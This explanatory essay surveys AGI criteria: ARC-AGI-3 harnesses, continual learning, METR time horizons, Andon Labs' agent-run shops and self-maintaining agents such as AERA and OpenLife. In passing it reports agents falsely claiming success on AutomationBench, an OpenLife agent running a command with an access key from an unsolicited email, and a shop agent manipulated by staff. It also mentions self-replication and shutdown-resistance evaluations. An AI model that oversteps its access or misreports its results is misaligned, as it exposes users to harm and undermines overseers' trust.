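Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same games played with different harnesses. With the standard harness, the model receives the current state of the game and whatever it wrote in its previous reply. Any reasoning it did not write down is lost before the next move. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's tools to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long.

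The size of the difference depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. In the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it is smallest at maximum effort and largest at low effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
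| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models from different companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their previous thoughts, and someone who lost everything between moves except a written note would also play badly. The standard score measures both how well a model learns and how well it chooses what to write down, so the higher Provider Adapter score comes closer to measuring learning alone.

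The Provider Adapter also differs from a harness that contains hints about the games, because it preserves the model's own reasoning and adds no prior knowledge from people. Such hints can work only on familiar games. In early tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By ARC Prize's measure, it learned these games faster than people do. But the measure favors models because it counts only actions, and a model can deliberate as long as it likes before each one. The human testers had a time limit, and they earned a bonus for finishing games rather than for using few actions. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games,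 or about $340 each, while the human testers' basic pay came to about $13 per game attempted.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a full score would not be proof of AGI, because the games are small, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Someone who starts a business, by contrast, has to decide what to aim for and may never find out whether a different plan would have worked better. A high score could also come from practice, since developers could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, and outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data. ARC Prize tried to guard against this by making the private games unlike the public ones.

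In 2024, Chollet proposed a different criterion, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single test can establish that this criterion has been met, though one test can provide evidence that it hasn't been. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but still gave inconsistent answers to some of the very easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

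### Keeping what was learned

Astra normally retains what it learns about a game only until the game ends, because playing doesn't change its weights, the numerical settings adjusted during training. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and its absence helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage.

A system built on a language model can store what it learns in three places:

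| Place | Example | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The current context | Working out a game's rules from the moves so far | Until the session ends | A model can take in only so much text at once |
| Notes outside the model | A file on a customer's preferences, which the agent looks up later | Until someone deletes or replaces it | The agent has to find the right note and apply it properly |
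| The model's weights | Further training on new cases | Until later training disturbs it | Forgetting |

Changing the weights is the classical approach. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task can ruin a model's performance on old ones. Different skills depend on many of the same weights, so changes made for one task affect others. Suppose a toy network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and that task A requires w₁ = 1, while task B requires w₁ + w₂ = 3. After learning A, the network has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Ordinary training on B raises both weights equally, because both affect the sum, and ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The network can now do B but not A. The values w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have worked for both tasks, but the training data for B doesn't distinguish them from any other pair that sums to 3.

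*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the classical remedies into four families, each of which would preserve performance on task A in this example. Replay mixes old examples from A into the training on B. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for A, in this case w₁. Gradient methods remove the part of each update that would interfere with A. Architectural methods freeze w₁ or add new weights for B. In real networks, which have billions of weights, it is much harder to tell which weights matter for which task.

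When a model learns a new skill, it often forgets less than the drop in its scores on old tasks would indicate. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which a model's score on an old task fell although the model still had the underlying knowledge, and freezing some layers largely prevented the drop. They also report that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples that someone else wrote.

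*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. The model had to learn three unrelated tasks in turn (software tool use, finance questions and biology) from 500 examples of each. One method left the weights alone and repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions. This raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Lessons stored outside the weights can therefore be lost too, when new instructions displace old ones. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It used the model's previous version as a teacher, so training on a new task also pulled the model towards its earlier behaviour.

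That stability is a drawback when facts change. The same study tested whether the methods could update facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without altering others. Methods that used an earlier version of the model as a teacher often failed to replace outdated facts, a problem termed "catastrophic memorizing" in the study. Reinforcement learning worked best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards. In tasks where an agent's actions changed the situation it faced next, a written playbook and further training on examples both helped, though success still declined as the chain of tasks got longer. No method was best at everything, and larger models might behave differently.

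*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) reports the year's clearest practical success, though in a much narrower setting. It used Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to predict maintenance needs for each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones or keeping all the old data. Continual-learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. This shows that continual learning can lower costs when tasks are closely related, but it is weak evidence about an assistant that has to learn unrelated skills, such as accounting and then Finnish.

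Robots need to adjust more quickly. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a system, co-developed by LeCun, that corrects its model of the world while planning, for example when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than predicted. Some systems go further and rewrite their own code, which raises separate questions about how they keep themselves working.

### Do models need too much data?

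Language models take in far more text than people do, as Joscha Bach complained. A person who heard or read 20,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 150 million. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, more than ten thousand times as many. By this comparison, Astra resembles the player who needed 10 million games.

Defenders of language models often reply that pre-training, the long initial training on text, should be compared with evolution rather than with what a person learns in a lifetime. A newborn child already has the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while an untrained network starts with random weights. On this view, a person's lifetime learning corresponds to what a model learns after pre-training.

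Chollet's formula gives this reply limited support. It adds priors and experience together, so counting pre-training as a prior instead of as experience leaves the total unchanged if the system absorbs each piece of information the first time. The relabelling lowers the total only if the learner needs repetition. Experience includes a lesson again each time the learner fails to absorb it, while priors include only what the system knows at the start, however much data that took. Calling pre-training "evolution" can therefore hide a learner's inefficiency.

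Chollet's formula is also more favorable to language models because it counts only information relevant to the task. Text about Roman law contains almost nothing relevant to an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, so most of the internet barely affects the formula's score for that game. Bach's figure counts everything the model has read, which makes it more useful than Chollet's to someone who has to pay for the training or find the text, but less useful for judging how well a model copes with something new.

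Evolution also seems to supply a different kind of information from pre-training. Chollet calls it an extremely low-bandwidth channel that can pass on only what affected survival and stayed true for a very long time, and people share most of the result with other primates. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, and only part of that concerns the brain. A model's training text contains a great deal of chemistry and case law, which the genome can't contain and which the people who wrote the text had to learn during their lives. So pre-training covers what people get from both evolution and schooling. For the schooling part, the comparison with a human lifetime is fair, and models do badly in it.

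Evolution used up an immense number of lives to produce the genome, so it may be comparable to pre-training in the experience it consumes. But that doesn't show that pre-training is a good way to learn. Voss rejected evolution as a method for building AGI partly because it needs more trials than everyday problems allow.

Some small systems show that at least the grid puzzles don't require much data. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, has no pre-training. It starts from random weights on each puzzle and solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a somewhat larger network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and reached 13.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.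 All three systems score far below the leading language models and can do little besides puzzles. They support Bach's belief that machines could learn from much less data, but nobody has yet built the compact and general learner he describes.

If pre-training plays the part of evolution, a trained model should then learn about as efficiently as a person does. Astra did at least that well on ARC-AGI-3, where it worked out unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as the human baseline. Lasting skills are harder for models to acquire. Even with 500 examples of each task, Qwen3-8B lost some of what it had learned or failed to improve under most methods. A new employee, by contrast, can often remember something a colleague explained once nearly a year earlier.

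## Autonomy

Several definitions of AGI require a machine to manage without direction. This autonomy can mean the ability to work unsupervised, to choose subgoals, or to choose final goals. A shop assistant who can stock the shelves correctly from an order list while the owner is away can work unsupervised. If the owner asks only for a profitable shop, the assistant also has to choose subgoals, such as finding a cheaper supplier or opening on Sundays. An assistant who decided that the building would do more good as a library, and began lending books, would be choosing a final goal.

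A system can work unsupervised without choosing subgoals, as a thermostat does. The line between subgoals and final goals is less clear, because it depends on how much the instructions leave open. An owner who tells an assistant to "do something worthwhile with the building" has left most of the final goal to the assistant.

### What the definitions require

Most definitions of AGI require the first two abilities, at least by implication, and none clearly requires the third.

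| Definition | Unsupervised work | Choosing subgoals | Choosing final goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | Implied, since most jobs involve it | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes | Yes | No; the environment sets the reward |
| Chollet | Yes | Implied by ARC-AGI-3 | No; the tester sets the task |
| Sarma and colleagues | Only as far as the work demands | Only as far as the work demands | No |
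| Hendrycks and colleagues | Only within a test question | Only within a test question | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | On a separate scale | On a separate scale | No |

Goertzel and Pennachin's phrase "autonomous self-control" could cover final goals, but they did not say that it does. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to measuring autonomy over goals, because nobody tells the player how to win. But its designers set the winning conditions in advance, so the player discovers the goal rather than choosing it. Sarma and colleagues say that their definition emphasises measurable performance over autonomous goal-pursuit.

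Leaving final goals out makes systems easier to test. A benchmark scores a system by its success at something the testers have chosen. If a system chose its own goal, they could measure how well it achieved that goal, but they would need another standard to judge whether the goal was a good one. Another reason is that people who pay for AI mostly want it to pursue their goals.

### From tool to agent

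Morris and colleagues rate autonomy by the role the AI plays alongside a person. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces their scale, which starts above a level with no AI. The examples below are from the original paper.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Checking grammar |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents |
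| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI set goals and divide tasks as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does some of the parts | Predicting protein structures for research |
| 5. Agent | The AI works on its own | A fully independent personal assistant |

Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but Morris and colleagues point out that people may prefer a lower level for some tasks, for safety or other reasons. A novelist, for example, might use a model only to check grammar, even if it could write the whole book.

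Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take this further and treat autonomy as a design decision. They imagine one agent with a fixed model, set of tools and request, and change only the user's role, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The agent has the same ability whether it asks before buying a plane ticket or buys it without asking. Designers can also give a poor agent complete freedom, and it will then fail without supervision. A high level on either scale is therefore weak evidence of ability until someone checks the results.

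*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes, on safety grounds, building the most independent systems. It ranks agents as more autonomous when users give less input and developers write less of the program in advance. The amount of user input roughly indicates how much an agent works unsupervised. The amount of prewritten code matters because a model can't choose its own subgoals when developers have written out every step.

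### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much a system can do without help comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. Length here means the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

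To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do many of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%.

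The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. Each is a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. The instructions contain everything needed to do the task, and METR compares the human testers to new hires who don't know the project. Someone familiar with the project would often be quicker.

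METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 4 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By May, METR was warning that it had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. It added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably a 50% horizon, since METR usually leads with that figure.

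The 80% horizon is much shorter. METR's original figures for GPT-5 in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), so the 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over 7 hours.

### Where the failures fall

A simple model of failure shows what to make of that ratio. Suppose that a system gets through each hour of a task with 95% probability, whatever happened in the hours before, and that one failure ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is 0.95^t, so

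- its 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 hours;
- its 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.95 = 4.4 hours;
- its 99% horizon is ln 0.99 / ln 0.95 = 0.2 hours, or about 12 minutes.

The ratio of the first two is 3.1 for any hourly rate, because the rate cancels out. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5, so its failures did not follow this pattern. The next table compares an S-shaped curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two figures, with a constant failure rate that gives the same 50% horizon.

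| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Curve through METR's figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 98% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 5% | 23% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and better on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to widen the ratio between the task lengths at which a system succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. If a system had a 99% chance of getting through each hour on half its tasks and a 60% chance on the other half, its 50% horizon would be 5.7 hours and its 80% horizon just under an hour, a ratio of nearly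 6.

How closely a model needs to be supervised depends on whether its failure rate is constant or its failures cluster in certain kinds of task. With a constant failure rate, every long task is risky and checking more often is the only remedy. If the failures cluster, a supervisor who can recognise the risky kinds of task can leave the model alone with the others for much longer. Otherwise, the supervisor has to check everything.

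METR couldn't easily measure a 99% time horizon, the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Yet an agent that sends payments or deletes files may need to be more than 99% reliable.

### How far to trust the horizons

The trend is more robust than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Human times in the November suite are mostly estimates too. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling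 mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress since early 2025 has been in the harder range.

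The larger doubt is whether time horizons measured on tidy tasks carry over to ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). These results fall far short of finishing a week's work half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's data. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, where the real horizon was about nine minutes.

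An 80% horizon on real requests can mislead in its own way. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, no model or person could reach 80% at any length, and Naam discusses this objection. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is probably too large for impossible requests to explain all of it. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

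### Who chooses the subgoals?

A time horizon mostly measures unsupervised work on a task that someone else has specified. Records of how people use agents show more about who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so its autonomy also depended on who was instructing it.

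Anthropic has tested Claude's choice of subgoals at points in real research sessions where the researcher was about to make a poor choice. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the Mythos Preview model picked a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This selection favours the model, because a random sample would have included many good decisions, which are harder to improve on. Anthropic cautions that Claude has not yet shown the judgement to choose which problems matter most.

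In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, but whoever leads a project decides what to try next, so the figure is better evidence of setting subgoals than of working unsupervised. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and dividing the research into different pieces could change the percentage. If the method stayed the same, though, it is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

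METR had unusual access to Anthropic for an outside assessment in October 2026. It concluded that AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Faster progress also doesn't establish autonomy, since a good enough tool could double the pace of research without leading any of it.

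OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

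Choosing a good research question may be harder for models than working on one. In its November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use. Faisal reports that none was good enough, although Opus 5.5's was "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model's attempt had been clearly below the bar.

### Shops run by models

Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI agents, gives models whole businesses to run. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the aim is to expose safety problems in real use before they can do widespread harm. The company began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, a version of Claude called Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. The business lost money in its first phase because the agent made mistakes and customers talked it into discounts.

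In the second phase, Claudius had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and some AI colleagues. Anthropic reports that it became much better at finding stock and charging enough to make a profit, but that its eagerness to please still made it an easy target for staff who set out to exploit it. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the changes were made all at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom also quickly manipulated the agent that ran a machine there.

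Within a year Andon Labs had moved on to shops and cafés. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna advertised jobs, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and hired two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's voice 13 days after the opening, reports growing revenue, sales agreements with local artists and a new book club. Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm, and Andon Labs has announced that the café's sales were 44,000 kronor, roughly $5,000. Mona lost money on one event and justified the loss as exposure for the café, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*.

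These trials involve many more subgoals than a benchmark does. Luna, for example, started a book club without being told to. The trials are weaker evidence that the agents run the businesses well, since most of the accounts come from Andon Labs or its agents, and revenue can grow while a shop loses money. The agents also depend on people for more than "AI-run" implies. Andon Labs supplied the three-year lease and formally employs the staff.

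The trials don't show an agent choosing a final goal. Andon Labs had already chosen the shop before Luna wrote a post justifying it. The post favors running a shop over mining Bitcoin because dealing with unreliable suppliers and broken tools teaches things that computation can't, but a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any assignment.

### Can a system be general without being autonomous?

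Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general AI need not be an agent. It could instead be a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources and then stops. For the shop, one service might compare suppliers, another forecast demand and a third draft a job advertisement, while the owner decided what to do with the results. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could extend to any kind of work. Only the collection as a whole would be general, as with ten thousand single-job programs, but Drexler's collection could also produce new programs.

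In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. For example, the system could estimate the probability that a drug lowers blood pressure, but it would have no goal of getting anyone to take it. Its developers would train it to explain the world, not to please people or act on their behalf. Bengio and his colleagues also proposed using it to check AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm.

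If either proposal worked, the result could count as AGI under a definition based on ability, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. It would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it would not be "highly autonomous". That difference should matter much less to someone who wants cures or proofs than to someone who wants a machine to run a shop.

The main argument against both is that hard problems can't be solved without choosing subgoals. METR gives debugging a complex system as its typical long task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Proving a theorem that fits in one line can also take thousands of decisions about which intermediate result to attempt next. A person who spent ten minutes on each decision would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to make a thousand of them, and might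 well choose worse than the machine.

Drexler and Bengio can accept most of this. A system that looks for intermediate results while working out an answer chooses subgoals, but these concern only the calculation and end with it. Drexler treats planning as another limited service, which produces a plan that people can reject. So a system could at least prove theorems without acting on anything outside itself.

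The reply is less convincing when the answer depends on facts nobody has yet collected. For example, a researcher who sees an odd result designs the next experiment around it, and a shopkeeper who gets no answer from one supplier emails another. Scientist AI could suggest each experiment and leave people to run it, which would work well if experiments were few and slow. In software research, where an agent can run hundreds in a day, people would either slow the work down or approve suggestions without reading them.

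Developers can also easily turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. A short program can prompt a model for the next action, carry it out, return the result to the model and repeat, which is how most of today's agents work. Such an agent may perform worse than one trained for the purpose, but a model that can identify what a good shopkeeper would do next already has much of the ability to run a shop. Whether it runs one depends largely on whether someone writes the program and gives it the necessary access, such as to a bank account.

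## Self-maintenance

An agent that ran a shop for several years would also have to keep itself running. "Self-maintenance" can mean that a system repairs its own knowledge and software, pays for the computing it runs on, or produces its own physical parts, as a living cell does. People do all three when they correct mistaken beliefs, earn a living and grow new skin, but a machine could do any one without the others.

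### Repairing knowledge and software

AERA, short for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, is an early design for an AGI that can look after itself. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) wanted machines that could keep working for long periods after leaving the lab, in conditions their designers had not foreseen. Because no programmer could write all the necessary knowledge in advance, AERA starts from a "seed", a small program with a few goals, some basic commands and simple models of what those commands do, and builds the rest from experience.

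The name lists the three requirements:

- Autocatalysis means that the system's parts produce and replace one another in the course of normal operation.
- Endogeny means that the system's behaviour comes from its own goals and workings. An operator can give it instructions, but it weighs them against what it already knows.
- Reflectivity means that the system records its own operations in a form it can analyse, so that it can model and change itself.

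AERA's parts are small models, each linking a cause to an effect. For example, one might link the movement of a hand holding a block to the movement of the block. AERA can run this model forwards to predict where the block will go, or backwards to turn the goal of moving the block into the subgoal of grasping it. It checks each prediction against what happens, and deletes models that are often wrong or that it hasn't used for a long time.

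AERA also tracks the success rate of each type of prediction. If the rate falls far enough below its previous best, AERA searches recent events for an explanation, with a priority proportional to the fall. Other things being equal, a drop from 90% to 60% gets three times the priority of a drop from 90% to 80%. The explanations are guesses based on the rule of thumb that causes come before effects, and AERA later deletes the bad ones. Nivel and colleagues prevented AERA from rewriting its motivations because a system that could do so might escape its designers' constraints.

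In two experiments, a prototype watched two people talk in a virtual room and then took the place of either one. In the first, one person told the other to pick up coloured blocks and put them in particular places. After watching for about two and a half minutes, the prototype could play both roles without error. It had also learned that it could get a block moved by asking the other person to move it. In the second, an interviewer asked about recycling bottles, cans and other objects, using a vocabulary of 100 words. The prototype started with no grammar, but after about 20 hours of observation it put words in the right order, pointed at the right objects, took turns and gave suitable answers, all without mistakes.

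This was impressive for a system that started with so little, but the task was to conduct the interview as two of its developers had. The experiments also tested learning much more than repair. Nivel and colleagues had built a way for AERA to monitor its workload and drop less important goals when overloaded, but the prototype did not use it.

Agents built on language models now do similar upkeep in much less controlled environments. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for about twelve weeks on the open internet. The underlying model keeps no memory between sessions, so each agent keeps files about who it is and how to act, and reads them at the start of each session. Background programs tidy the agent's notes, suggest changes to those files, and either write missing scripts or ask a person for whatever they can't build.

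One agent, sami, stores its memory as short statements joined by links for relations such as cause and time. A language model judges how strong each link should be. Masumori and colleagues compared this network with a simpler method, in which the model reads a keyword index of the whole memory before answering. On twelve questions, answers found through the network scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance and those found through the index scored 2.36, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that the network uses fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads), since it used 721 per question and the index used 20,226.

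These language-model agents know far more than AERA did, but AERA corrects the models it acts with, while they edit only the text and code around a network whose weights stay the same. Another OpenLife agent, liv, took an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. The agents responded by keeping notes on how far to trust each contact. Such notes can prevent a repeat of the mistake, but they don't remove the tendency that led to it.

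Language-model agents can often fix a fault once someone points it out, and debugging is one of their main uses. They are worse at noticing faults themselves. On AutomationBench, for example, they falsely reported success. AERA can notice faults more easily because it predicts specific events and can soon check whether they happen. In OpenLife, people still repaired failures throughout the run.

Any definition of AGI that requires lasting learning or long unsupervised work also requires the system to correct its own knowledge. A system that keeps learning will also learn things that are false or soon out of date, and unless it can find and replace them, it will get worse at its job. A definition that tests a system in a single session doesn't require this ability, since people can correct the system between tests.

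### Paying its own way

OpenLife's main purpose was to find out whether agents could support themselves. Masumori and colleagues work on artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the processes of life in software, robots or chemistry. They gave the six agents no task. Each call to a model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget would stop, which the researchers counted as death. Unlike Andon Labs' agents, which started with a business chosen for them, these had to find their own livelihood.

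No agent earned enough to keep going before the $600 starting balance ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a "basic income" of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger bought sami's book of twenty essays for $5, enough for eight hours at that rate. It was the first money any agent had earned on its own. Another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, so a lack of output was not the problem.

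Masumori and colleagues attribute AI agents' difficulty maintaining themselves to both the agents and the internet. Websites require phone numbers and proof that the user is human, so an agent can't easily open an account or get paid. They also found that language models can competently solve the problems they are given but are "markedly weaker" at finding problems whose solution would keep them running.

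The agents became more active without prompting, but this is poor evidence of a drive to survive. Most of the increase came after the researchers removed a default instruction saying the agents had no independent goals and began describing them as "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents may have been acting to fit the new description. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

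Hendrycks and colleagues treat self-support as separate from AGI. They define "Self-Sustaining AI" as AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they list it among several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that an early evaluation found no evidence that GPT-4 could replicate itself or become difficult to shut down.

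Self-maintenance and general intelligence are separate properties. A trading program that earned enough to rent its own server could support itself while doing nothing but trade, and a general system could depend entirely on its owner, as a scientist can depend on a grant. The distinction is less clear under OpenAI's charter. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work should be able to earn enough to pay for its computing, if the law and its owners allowed it. But the charter requires only that the system can do the work, and someone else could keep the money.

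### Producing its own parts

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the way a living cell makes and maintains itself. Proteins called enzymes drive the reactions that make the cell's materials, including more enzymes. These reactions also make the membrane, which maintains the conditions the enzymes need inside the cell. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but has to be built by people.

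Researchers have tried to build minimal self-maintaining systems in simulated chemistry and in small bubbles of lipid, the fatty material of cell membranes. Shirt-Ediss (2016) reviews both kinds in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* and regards them as rudimentary. Descriptions of AERA use some of the same vocabulary, but only its software renews itself, on a computer that someone else built. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that OpenLife is autopoietic.

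### Jaeger's argument

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, argues that without self-production there can be no AGI. The argument of Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, comes down to four premises:

1. General intelligence requires agency.
2. Agency requires goals of one's own.
3. Only self-producing organisms have goals of their own.
4. Computers and their programs are not self-producing organisms.

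If all four premises are true, no program running on today's kind of computer can be generally intelligent. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

#### General intelligence requires agency

This follows partly from how Jaeger defines general intelligence, which for him involves not only reasoning, problem solving and learning but also setting one's own goals and coping with ill-defined situations. He accepts that programs can beat people at well-defined tasks, citing Go and long mathematical proofs. The proof that OpenAI's model produced for the Navier–Stokes problem therefore doesn't contradict his view.

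ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, because GPT-6 Astra worked out for itself what counted as winning and had no need to survive. Jaeger could answer that each game is still what he calls a small world, in which every problem is well defined. That answer is weaker for open-ended tasks such as designing evaluations for METR, at which models improved within a year. They did not gain a need to survive during that year, so something else must explain the improvement.

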